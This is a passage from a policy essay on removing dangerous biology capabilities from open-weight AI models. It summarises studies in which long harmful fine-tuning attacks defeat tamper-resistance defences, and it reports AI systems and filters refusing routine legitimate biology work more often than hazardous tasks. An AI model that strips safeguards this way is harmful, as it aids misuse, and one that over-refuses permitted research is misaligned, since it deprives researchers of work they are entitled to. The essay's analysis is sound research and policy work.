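*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these defences against longer attacks. It first classified 15 methods by how they try to defeat an attacker. Twelve, including MLAC and TAR, try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour, an approach the paper calls anchoring. The other three, CTRAP, SEAM and SDD, let the model learn it but try to make its general ability collapse.

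They then built six of the defences, including CTRAP and SDD but not SEAM, into each of four models with seven or eight billion parameters. They fine-tuned each protected model at three learning rates, each time going through 9,000 harmful questions and answers three times. This gave 72 runs of 3,375 steps each. By comparison, Wang and colleagues' standard attack on SEAM lasted 250 steps, and the longest attack in the CTRAP tests lasted about 1,000 steps at the lowest of these three learning rates. Zloczower and colleagues measured general ability and harmfulness at 21 points in each run. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 by how useful the model's answers were to someone making a harmful request.

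All 72 runs ended with a more harmful model than the one the developer would have released. Harmfulness rose by 0.372 on average, with individual rises ranging from 0.022 to 0.520. Because a rise of 0.022 hardly matters, the comparison with undefended models is stronger evidence than the count. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six protected models, including CTRAP's and SDD's, finished with harmfulness between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over about the same stretch of training as in the undefended model, so many of the defences didn't delay the attacker much either.

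SDD did much better in its developers' own tests. After fine-tuning on up to 100 harmful examples, none of the protected Llama-2-7B-chat's answers received the highest harm rating, compared with 80 percent of the undefended model's. The two sets of tests used different models and scored harm differently. Even so, a defence that appears to work perfectly against a short attack can make almost no difference by the end of a long one.

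Zloczower and colleagues also tested CTRAP on Zephyr-7B. At the highest learning rate, the attack raised harmfulness from 0.028 to 0.521 and lowered general ability from 0.574 to 0.501. That is a drop in ability of about 13 percent, slightly more than the 10 percent that Hossain and colleagues allow before they count an attack as a failure, but far from the collapse that CTRAP is designed to cause. The undefended Zephyr scored 0.664, so the defence had already lowered ability by 0.090 at release, and the attack lowered it by another 0.073. More than half of the loss therefore affected everyone who used the model, although conditional degradation is meant to affect only those who retrain it for harm.

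Among the published figures, ability fell most steeply with VAA, an anchoring method that gives extra weight to the safety examples a model is most likely to forget. During the attack on Qwen3-8B, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and ended at 0.241, while general ability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255, leaving a model that would be of little use to an attacker.

VAA was also the only defence that kept harmfulness low, and it did so on only one model, Zephyr-7B, where harmfulness never passed 0.069 at any learning rate. But the protected model scored 0.425 for general ability at release, against 0.664 for the original. That is a large loss for ordinary users, and it leaves unclear whether harmfulness stayed low because VAA had made the model hard to retrain or because the model had become less able to answer anything usefully.

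Zloczower and colleagues attribute the failures to the narrow assumptions about the attacker in each defence's design. CTRAP simulates one step of an attack, other methods simulate a few steps or allow for small changes to the weights, and SDD and SEAM rely on a link between harmful and general training that the developer sets up before release. Once the attacker has moved the weights far enough, these assumptions may no longer hold. This explanation fits the two-weight example, though the experiment measured only harmfulness and ability, not how the gradients changed during the attack. It also fits Rosati and colleagues' conclusion that slow recovery can be guaranteed only if there are limits on how an attack proceeds. Conditional degradation tries to influence how an attack proceeds, but only in its early steps.

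The study's limits could have made the defences look better or worse than they are. Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack once, with a single dataset, and measured general ability on only 600 questions, which they had also used to choose settings for four of the six defences. VAA's success on Zephyr might not hold up under a longer attack. The attack also followed one simple recipe throughout, so an attacker free to adapt it could probably do better. Attacks in other evaluations, including *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026), have also got past defences of this kind, such as SEAM.

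The most important limit of these tests for capability suppression is that they concern refusal. Llama, Qwen and Zephyr already contained the knowledge behind most of the harmful answers, so the attacker only had to stop them from refusing. The CTRAP, SEAM and SDD papers also mostly tested refusal. In MLAC's experiment, the attacker did have to teach the model a skill, but it was a very simple skill and a very small model.

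A trap might work better or worse in a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge. The attacker would need far more training, and each step could damage general ability. But a longer attack would also move the weights further from the region where the developer designed harmful training to do damage. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers could set a trap in one of the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues, repeat the 10,000-step attack on it and on an ordinary filtered model, and compare the two models' general ability when the hazardous knowledge returns.

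## When the lost usefulness is worth bearing

Traps can't yet confine the damage to attackers, so honest users will bear some of it. The sixth premise of the case for broad removal is that the added difficulty for attackers outweighs this loss. A developer can test this premise by comparing the harm that further damage is expected to prevent with the value it would destroy, and accept the damage only while the harm prevented is greater.

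### The test and an invented example

A further step of suppression passes the test if

$$H \times d \times (1 - s) > C$$

- $H$ is the expected yearly harm from people who would misuse the capability if the developer stopped before this step. It is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size.
- $d$ is the share of that harm the step deters, because attackers give up or fail to recover the capability.
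- $s$ is the share of the deterred attackers who would switch to another model and do the same harm with it.
- $C$ is the yearly value that honest users lose, including the cost of finding another tool.

As an invented example, suppose the capability has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a trillion-dollar catastrophe, so $H$ is $100 million, and the damage from suppression costs users $20 million a year.

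| Harm deterred | Attackers who can switch | Harm prevented | Value lost | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | $5 million | $20 million | no |
| 60% | none | $60 million | $20 million | yes |
| 60% | 80% | $12 million | $20 million | no |

The last two rows differ only in the supply of other models. Suppression stops being worth the lost usefulness once more than two thirds of the deterred attackers can switch to another model. If nobody can switch, suppression is worth it even if it deters just over 20 percent of the harm.

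Substitutes can be worse than the original. If the 80 percent who switch can do only half as much harm with the other model, the suppression prevents $36 million of harm and is worth it again. Honest users can switch too, and a virologist who can move to another model in an afternoon loses only an afternoon's work rather than the value of every answer the damaged model would have given. Good substitutes lower $C$ as well as the harm prevented, though not necessarily by the same proportion.

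A developer also has to apply the test to each step separately. Suppose the first $5 million of damage deters 50 percent of the harm and another $15 million deters 10 percent more. With no switching, the second step does $15 million of damage to prevent only $10 million of harm, even though the two steps together prevent $60 million for $20 million. As suppression grew stronger, the resistance of the DETER models levelled off in much the same way.

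The 60 percent is the hardest figure to defend, because nobody has measured how much harm is prevented by making a capability harder to recover. Reversing the filters in protein models cost under $80, which would hardly stop someone prepared to pay for a laboratory. Suppression could prevent much more harm if attackers lacked the necessary skill or data, at least until someone posted retrained weights online.

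### Rare catastrophes and doubtful probabilities

The 1 in 10,000 figure is only a placeholder. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* notes that AI developers and government institutes now treat a major AI-enabled attack as a credible concern, but their concern doesn't establish a probability.

Evidence about how much models help is mixed. In April 2026, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI models for biological risks, found that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 beat all of SecureBio's human expert scores on tests of biological knowledge. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of novices doing laboratory work relevant to virology. Models from mid-2025 gave them no statistically significant help overall, though there were signs of help with individual steps. So few people in either group finished the whole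 procedure that the trial could easily have missed an effect.

Some people think a trillion-dollar catastrophe is worse than a million separate losses of a million dollars, because society might not recover from it. They can account for this by multiplying the prevented harm by a weight. The suppression is then worth it in the third row of the table if the weight is above about 1.7, and in the first row if it is above 4. But if every attacker can switch to an equally good model, the suppression prevents no harm, so it isn't worth it at any weight.

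The same weight applies to some of the users' losses. Vaccine research protects against catastrophes, so damage that slows it makes a severe pandemic slightly more likely. Suppose half of the $20 million loss is of this kind. A weight of 2 then raises the harm prevented in the third row to $24 million and the loss to $30 million. The weight would have to exceed 5 for the suppression to be worth it.

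Uncertainty about the probability can change the test's result. Suppose a developer thinks 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 are equally likely to be right. With 60 percent deterrence and 80 percent switching, the harm prevented is $120 million, $12 million or $1.2 million. Suppression passes the test on the average, about $44 million, but not on the middle estimate. However, $40 million of that average comes from the highest estimate, and a developer who can't tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000 may reasonably refuse to base the decision on that estimate.

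Such a person can instead calculate the probability at which the suppression breaks even. Under the same assumptions about deterrence and switching, that is about 1 in 6,000 per year, so the developer only has to judge whether the risk is higher. If another safeguard deters as much harm with less damage, it is the better choice however likely the catastrophe is.

### Whether attackers could use another model

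OpenAI had to consider substitutes before it released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to what it calls High capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. It also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

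In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a skilled attacker with a seven-figure computing budget who could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods to make one version of gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and another as capable as possible in cybersecurity.

The biology version did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model already rated below High, on all but one of OpenAI's biology tests. On tests from SecureBio, it roughly matched o3 and scored about 3 to 5 points higher than the open model DeepSeek R1-0528. The extra cybersecurity training hardly helped. On most of the biology tests, an open rival scored about as well as or better than gpt-oss did before this training. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities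 already available, and their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

For a developer deciding whether to accept collateral damage, this suggests that many attackers could have switched to rival models. Wallace and colleagues did not give those models the same extra training, so they probably underestimated how dangerous the models could become. But they acknowledge that benchmark scores leave out things that might matter to an attacker, such as how easy a model is to fine-tune and how often it makes up facts.

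The study also included a mild form of suppression. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's pretraining data and cut several biology datasets by about half. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI had not cut in this way. The cuts apparently did little to reduce either the model's usefulness in biology or its potential for harm.

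Wallace and colleagues warn against looking only at what each release adds, because a series of open models, each slightly better than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any single release seeming to matter. The same problem arises when each developer's decision to suppress a capability is judged separately. Suppose the attackers in the invented example could use either of two equally good models, and suppression would cost each model's users $20 million. If only one developer suppresses the capability, every attacker uses the other model and the damage prevents no harm. If both suppress it, they prevent $60 million of harm at a total cost to users of $40 million.

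The models that OpenAI used for comparison in 2025 are now far behind. In June 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model called GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025, and that it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that leading open models trailed closed ones in cybersecurity by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

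Open models have improved since then. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared GLM-5.2 with Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, while the best US models averaged 28.5. Moonshot has since released Kimi K3's weights, as TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports. In August, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws. The closed models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

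A developer who released a model as capable as gpt-oss today could therefore expect nearly all deterred attackers to have a better alternative, so damaging it would achieve almost nothing. Damaging a model well ahead of other open ones could achieve more, but only for a while. If, in the invented example, no deterred attacker can switch to another model for six months and 80 percent can after that, suppression prevents $36 million of harm in the first year and $12 million in each later year, while users lose $20 million every year. The total loss catches up with the total harm prevented after three years. In practice, users would probably move to newer models before then, which would reduce their loss too.

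The evidence for biology is thinner, because the UK and joint assessments cover only cybersecurity. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models in biology as well. To measure how easily someone could get answers by trying different models, Marshall and colleagues put 398 high-risk or dual-use biology questions to 52 models. The most permissive, DeepSeek-V3.1, answered 95.2 percent, and combining it with other models raised that only to 97.5 percent. They did not check whether the answers were correct or useful, so the results show that one company's refusals are easy to get around, but not that the permissive model is an equally good substitute.

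### Protecting a model without damaging it

A company that hosts its own model can leave the weights intact and use classifiers to block dangerous requests and answers. The model loses no knowledge, and the company can adjust the classifiers after release. Marshall and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro twice, some weeks apart. Its refusal rate on risky questions rose from 45.5 to 73.5 percent, mostly because of new filtering outside the model, while its answers to harmless questions hardly changed. A host can also watch for suspicious use. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that Anthropic blocked scientists whose work with its models could have supported weapons development. These safeguards require the company to control access and keep the weights secure. Casper and colleagues point out that anyone running an open-weight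 model can turn the filters off.

Classifiers also cause collateral damage by blocking legitimate work. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 61 routine tasks adapted from published biology and 46 invented tasks with a hidden hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, the agents refused between 7 and 74 percent of the routine tasks and between 1 and 62 percent of the hazardous ones. Nearly all the combinations refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. Most refusals came from the provider's filter. With GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40 percent of the routine tasks, while the model declined 4 percent.

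Wintermute and colleagues suspect that the filters react to vocabulary. A request about antivenom research includes the name of the toxin to be neutralised, whereas a hazardous request may contain no alarming words. That would also explain why Marshall and colleagues found much less over-refusal. Most of their 52 models answered more than 98 percent of the harmless questions, though the strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered only 76.3 percent. Their harmless questions were mostly short and conceptual. A vaccine researcher's request for an agent to analyse viral data is closer to the routine tasks, where a refusal at any step can end the whole job.

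Withholding the weights makes these controls possible and spares hosted users any damage from suppression, but people lose the benefits of an open release. UK AISI lists private hosting, adaptation to particular tasks, a stable model that no provider can change or withdraw, and safety research that requires the weights. For some users, losing these could easily be worse than having a slightly damaged open model. Withholding also requires good security, and its benefit shrinks as other open models catch up. UK AISI describes the time before they do as a chance for defenders to prepare.

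A staged release gives defenders time to fix security flaws before a model's weights become public. Z.ai withheld the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while selected security partners had access, then released them, according to the article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The company says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. This approach avoids permanent damage to the model, but it needs partners who can fix flaws quickly enough to make a delay worthwhile. Two weeks may be long enough to patch important software but is far too short to develop and distribute a vaccine, so a short delay makes much less sense for biological knowledge.

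Casper and colleagues discuss a longer intermediate stage, in which users run part of the model and the developer keeps the remaining layers on its own servers. This would let the developer monitor use without damaging the model. But the constant exchange of data makes the model slower, and researchers don't yet know how easily an attacker could reconstruct the missing layers.

Deletable weights like those SGTM creates also let a developer make two versions of a model, a restricted one for the public and a fuller one for vetted users. Marshall and colleagues propose dividing biology into three tiers. General users would get harmless biology, including harmless questions about risky subjects. Vetted researchers would also get dual-use material, such as general methods of engineering viruses. Almost no one would get the third tier, a very small set of the most dangerous topics.

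A developer can spare the people most likely to notice the damage by releasing two versions, a damaged one for the public and a fuller one for vetted users. If vetted users account for $15 million of the $20 million loss in the invented example, this leaves a loss of $5 million plus the cost of vetting. Even if 80 percent of attackers could switch, the $12 million of harm prevented would then justify damaging the public version, provided vetting cost less than $7 million. The developer still has to keep the fuller weights secure and watch for misuse by people it has approved, since scientific training does not rule out dangerous intentions, as the case reported by CBS News shows.

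### Who bears the loss

Under the test, a loss of $20 million counts the same whether it costs 20 million people a dollar each or ten laboratories $2 million each. Damage from suppression is closer to the second case, because it falls mostly on people whose work resembles an attacker's, while nearly everyone benefits a little from the lower risk of catastrophe.

Virologists stand to lose the most because their subject is closest to the dangerous capabilities being removed. Similarly, Marshall and colleagues found that the harmless questions the strictest models refused were concentrated in subjects close to dangerous ones, such as virology and biosafety.

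How much vaccine developers lose when a public model is damaged depends heavily on where they work. In April 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research. heise's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind* lists the drug companies Amgen and Moderna among the first partners and says that only qualified US companies could get access at launch. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) says the company opened it to eligible organisations worldwide in September. Selected developers working on vaccines, diagnostics and early-warning systems can use it for free, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*. These developers might lose almost nothing if a public model were damaged.

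Even a well-known institution can lose access when it matters. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reports that Claude blocked researchers from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. A yearly average of lost usefulness hides such losses, because an hour of a virologist's time is worth far more during an outbreak than in an ordinary week.

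Security defenders face the same difficulty with knowledge that is useful for both attack and defence. Axios reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models after the safeguards on US models blocked its requests. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more, according to The Next Web. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because criminals can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both can be right, since a company with skilled staff may lose more from a weakened model than it gains from weaker attackers, while a hospital that would never have used the model for defence only gains.

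Laboratories without vetted access have the fewest options. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks applicants to prove their identity and affiliation and to describe a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. They must also confirm they have channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person who oversees access. All applicants except some government bodies must cover OpenAI's liabilities to third parties if someone breaks the terms. A small university group may lack the lawyers and security staff that a drug company already has for this. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says the standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

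In September 2026, Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick asked several models to research how saponin, a soap-like substance, breaks open mammalian cells in clinical samples (*Asking open models about molecular biology*, bede.im, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Quick, a molecular biologist, graded the other models' answers. The older Claude Opus 5 scored 75 percent. The open-weight models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each scored 85 percent at their highest effort setting, and DeepSeek's answer cost five cents.

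This anecdote covers one question and one grader. It concerns refusals, and nothing in it suggests that anyone had damaged the weights of Opus 5.5. But it does show that a user can lose little when a good substitute is available. A laboratory that can't get vetted access will often have to use an open-weight model as its substitute. If developers damaged the biology knowledge in those models to stop attackers from recovering it, the laboratory would lose that option too, and it might be less able than a determined attacker to restore the knowledge.

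## Who should decide how much damage is acceptable

Developers have mostly decided alone how much capability to remove from their models. A university laboratory that loses its last useful model to this suppression has usually had no say in the decision. Developers have often settled several separate issues at once by choosing one filter for their training data.

### Three decisions that need different knowledge

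Whoever suppresses a capability has to decide which capabilities are dangerous, how much recovery cost is enough, and how much usefulness may be lost.

Judging which capabilities are dangerous requires knowing the science and what attackers lack, and governments keep some of that knowledge secret. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* recommends that governments and developers set standard tests that aren't tied to particular pathogens, starting with capabilities that could help cause a pandemic. *Position* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) argues that capability control should impose hard limits in every context, so that nobody gets detailed instructions for making a human pathogen more lethal, however good their reason for asking. A company may refuse to supply such instructions, but it has no mandate to decide for a whole society which knowledge is off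 limits, so that decision also needs public authority.

Engineers can measure how much it costs to recover a capability, but they can't tell from the model whether $80 or $80,000 would be enough to stop an attacker. That depends on who might attack, how much money and skill they have, and whether they could find the data. Security services know more about this than machine-learning researchers do.

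Whoever decides how much usefulness a model may lose has to know what the affected researchers use it for. A virologist can estimate how much a damaged model would delay a vaccine study. But deciding how much delay to accept for a slightly lower risk of catastrophe is a judgement about values, and knowledge of virology isn't enough to make it.

The three decisions also constrain one another. If the definition of danger is broader, more harmless work will be closely related to what is being removed, and making the dangerous capabilities harder to recover may require more damage. Whoever limits the loss of usefulness therefore needs to know how much protection each possible limit would provide.

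### What Evo 2's developers left out

The Arc Institute, a California nonprofit, developed the genome model Evo 2 with the chip company NVIDIA and several universities. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues explain that they left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes out of the training data, as they had for the first Evo model. They wanted to avoid spreading the ability to design viruses that cause disease in people.

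The exclusion went well beyond that aim by also covering viruses of crops, livestock and fungi. "We just wanted to be extra careful," Brian Hie, one of the senior researchers, told The New York Times (2026). Excluding animal viruses is easy to defend, since they can spread to people. Excluding crop viruses is harder to justify, because Maiwald and colleagues' experiments with protein models suggest that it does little to weaken a model on human viruses. Arc couldn't have known this in early 2025, and genome models may behave differently from protein models.

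The exclusion also affects medicine. The New York Times notes that doctors use viruses to carry genes into patients' cells. Many of these carriers derive from viruses that infect humans, so the exclusion makes a genome model less useful to gene therapy researchers.

Brixi and colleagues worked on the exclusion and on safety tests for Evo 2 with Bloomfield and colleagues, who had called for governance of biological models in *AI and biosecurity* (2024) after the first Evo appeared. These experts brought relevant knowledge but were not an independent check, because three of them had co-authored the first Evo paper. One of the three, the Stanford professor Tina Hernandez-Boussard, is also an author of the Evo 2 paper, and her laboratory helped with the safeguards, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains* (2025).

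Brixi and colleagues published three kinds of evidence that the exclusion had worked. Evo 2 was bad at predicting the genomes of eukaryotic viruses, its scores for mutations in human viral proteins did not correlate with laboratory measurements, and its attempts to complete such proteins were essentially random. The same results show virologists how much the model is missing. The team also checked whether the model worked about equally well on genetic variants from different human populations. A similar comparison across fields of research would have shown what each field lost.

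They acknowledged that further training might undo the exclusion and urged caution, but they did not estimate how much effort that would take. They therefore decided how much usefulness to give up without knowing how much harder the exclusion made it to recover the capability.

### ESM3-open and the choices of other developers

EvolutionaryScale, the company behind the protein model ESM3, explained less. In the model card for the open version, the company says it removed virus-related data and some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins. The only reason it gives is that safety is an important part of the model.

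Biohub's launch announcement, *ESM3*, describes a responsible development framework that the company's scientists drew up from their own experience. They promised to keep government, policy and civil society informed, which is less than asking for their views. The announcement doesn't mention the removal of viral proteins from the training data, although it highlights what earlier ESM models had done with such proteins. BioNTech and InstaDeep had fine-tuned one of those models on coronavirus spike proteins and flagged all 16 variants of concern before the World Health Organization designated them. Removing viral proteins makes a model a worse starting point for that kind of work, though a company like BioNTech could probably train the knowledge back in as easily as an attacker could.

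The ESM team, now at the nonprofit research organisation Biohub, has changed its approach. *ESMC 6B*, Biohub's model card for a 2026 successor, describes an internal safety team that assesses benefits as well as risks before release. Biohub released the weights. It also put guardrails against controlled pathogens and toxins on its own platform, but these don't affect anyone who runs a downloaded copy. The card doesn't state whether Biohub left viral proteins out of the training data.

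Unlike Evo's developers, the developers of *Protein Set Transformer*, a model for studying viruses, chose to train on viral data. They judged the risk to be low, partly because only 0.2 percent of the viruses in their training data infect humans. They may well be right, but they were judging their own work, as Arc and EvolutionaryScale were.

### How scientists responded

Much of the published criticism concerns restrictions on pathogen data in general. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* reports that some experts fear such restrictions would slow research and international collaboration, and cites the World Health Organization's view that sharing pathogen genomes is crucial for detecting and responding to epidemics. This is a strong argument against restricting access to the data, but a weaker one against Evo 2's exclusion, which left every genome as available as before. A more direct objection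 to the exclusion comes from experts who doubt that leaving out pathogen data prevents much, because design methods often rely on other data or on publicly available data.

Other scientists want more control. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed a framework for governing certain biological data the way institutions handle sensitive health records. In Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace*, engineers who work in vaccine manufacturing and public health security support continued research on AI-designed viruses that attack bacteria. They mention Evo 2's exclusion without complaint and ask whether safeguards are developing fast enough. So not everyone close to vaccine work sees the lost usefulness as the main problem.

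### The claims of each candidate

Developers have the strongest practical claim to decide, because they know what goes into the model and can change it before training starts. But a company that sells access will hear from a large drug manufacturer sooner than from a few university laboratories, and a developer who looks only at average performance can miss what those laboratories lose. When Maiwald and colleagues removed all viral proteins from their largest model's training data, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5 percent of the lost performance at predicting viral proteins. They were also the only family for which the researchers were confident that predictions of mutation effects had got worse. Performance on influenza's family hardly changed.

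Defenders of developers can reply that many people who build biological models are biologists, and that a nonprofit like Arc has no paying customers to favour. This addresses the charge of commercial bias but leaves the one about oversight unanswered. A developer that gives a model away also loses no revenue by removing too much, while a single case of misuse could ruin its reputation.

Independent assessors, who have no product to protect, could measure the damage and how hard the dangerous capabilities are to recover. Such tests are scarce. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release. One objection is that assessors depend on developers for access. *The time window before biological AI spreads* points out that a model's capabilities depend on its training data, so outsiders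 can't easily evaluate what closed datasets make possible. Developers could address this by letting assessors inspect the data. A more serious objection is that being good at measuring a loss doesn't give assessors the right to accept it on someone else's behalf. They should therefore supply the measurements and let others decide how much damage is acceptable.

Regulators have the right to decide how much damage is acceptable if a legislature grants it. They can also see secret intelligence about attackers and bind every developer at once. The usual worry is that they would be too cautious, because the public will blame them for an attack but will never hear of a vaccine delayed by a year. The law could require them to publish and justify their estimates of both the expected loss and the expected protection. That wouldn't remove the bias, but it would give affected researchers specific estimates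 to challenge.

The affected scientists know best what a damaged model can no longer do and whether another tool could replace it. But they also have an interest in keeping their tools, and it is hard to find anyone who can speak for them all. For example, Curtis, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Rosetta Commons community Response to NIST Request for Information*, offered the US standards agency a view from the protein-design community, but stated that their opinions were not official positions of Rosetta Commons and didn't necessarily represent other members. Scientists could still write the questions that test for damage and comment on the results, without a veto.

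The public has the best claim to decide how to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the benefits of the research, because it bears the risk and would share in the benefits. It can set a limit on lost usefulness even though most people can't interpret a fine-tuning experiment and some details are too dangerous to publish. Britain faced a comparable problem with research on human embryos. A committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock heard from scientists but chose the limit itself. In 1984 it recommended 14 days after fertilisation, and Parliament later made that law.

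In the most defensible arrangement, a public authority would define the dangerous capabilities and decide how hard they must be to recover, with advice from scientists and security services. It would also limit how much usefulness a model could lose, after hearing from affected researchers and a panel of ordinary citizens. The developer would choose how to meet these two requirements, and independent assessors would test whether the model did. If no method met both, the developer would have to keep the weights private or ask the authority to reconsider the requirements in public. This process would be too slow for every small research model, so it should apply only to models that add substantially to what is already available.

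### When other developers don't hold back

Even a carefully chosen limit achieves little if it binds only one developer and attackers can use another model. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models. Many are too specialised or too weak to replace Evo 2, but attackers need only one that offers the suppressed capability.

Restraint mattered more for Evo 2 than one would expect from that number, because the model was among the largest fully open ones of any kind and had few close substitutes when it came out. Restraint could also influence other developers. Brixi and colleagues cite voluntary commitments on responsible AI and protein design, and a prominent example makes it easier to ask others for such commitments. But other developers don't have to follow the example, and one that ignores it may attract the users that a more careful developer has turned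 away.

A developer could promise to suppress a capability only as long as no comparable open model offers it. Honest users would then not have to put up with the collateral damage after the protection had stopped working. However, a rival could end everyone's restraint by releasing one undamaged open model, so conditional promises work best among developers who have agreed on the condition beforehand.

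The framework that Axios describes is attractive because controls on data could bind many developers at once. But most of the relevant protein sequences are already public, so the controls would mainly affect new data. The authority running them would still have to weigh protection against lost research.

### What current rules require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model giving expert-level help with biological weapons. They must explain how they test for dangerous capabilities and how they decide whether their safeguards are adequate. When they release a model, they must describe its intended uses, but they don't have to report how safeguards affected its performance.

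The same is true of New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027 and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and adds annual independent audits from 2028. Its duties also concern risk, but auditors who already have access to a company's tests would be in a good position to check for collateral damage if the legislature asked them to.

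The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to addressing how hard dangerous capabilities should be to recover. It is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to set criteria for acceptable risk and to use safeguards that are robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning, given how they plan to release the model. The code calls for measures in proportion to the risk, which leaves room to consider side effects, but it doesn't limit how much usefulness a model can lose or require companies to test for that loss.

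Three major proposals were pending in Congress in early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before release. Because these powers concern the risk a model poses, the regulator would have no reason to use them against a developer that removed all of a model's knowledge of virology to win approval.

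Some of these rules would also miss the models whose developers have gone furthest in removing data. California's law covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above $10^{25}$. Brixi and colleagues estimate that training the largest Evo 2 took $2.25 \times 10^{24}$ operations, about a 44th of the Californian threshold and less than a quarter of the European one. A 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold of $10^{23}$ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but President Trump revoked the order a month before Evo 2 came out. In August 2026, Forkast, a trade news site, reported that the White House's framework for reviewing advanced models left out open-weight ones.

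These laws can penalize a developer for suppressing too little but not for suppressing too much. Paying customers give developers some reason to avoid suppressing too much, but researchers who depend on free models have much less influence.

### How biology oversees its own dangerous research

Biologists already have rules for weighing the benefits of risky research against its dangers. The US government's 2024 policy on dual-use research covers federally funded work with certain pathogens and toxins if the work could, for example, make a pathogen spread more easily. Researchers first check whether the policy applies to their experiment. A committee at their institution then weighs the risks and benefits and helps draw up a plan to reduce the risks. The funding agency has to approve the plan. Work that might produce a more dangerous pandemic pathogen also needs review by the department that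 funds it, which has to consider whether the benefits justify the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question.

The policy was due to take effect in May 2025. That month, an executive order required the White House science office to revise or replace it and suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The policy's text is still a useful guide for decisions about AI because it requires reviewers to consider benefits and safer alternatives. A reviewer of a damaged AI model could likewise ask whether hosting the undamaged model, or releasing it in stages, would give similar protection while hindering researchers less.

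The comparison has limits. An institution can stop an experiment halfway, but nobody can recall downloaded weights, so a review of an open model has to finish before release. The research policy also depends on federal funding, so a privately funded company can work outside it. The policy encourages but doesn't require institutions to oversee computer models that could directly help someone design a dangerous pathogen. Its first reviewers work for the same institution as the researchers they review, which is a weaker form of the problem with letting developers judge themselves.

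### What a developer should publish before release

Developers don't have to wait for a new law to make their decisions easier to check. They could start by publishing a recovery-cost curve, which shows how much of the capability an attacker can restore with a given budget. For a budget $b$, the curve is

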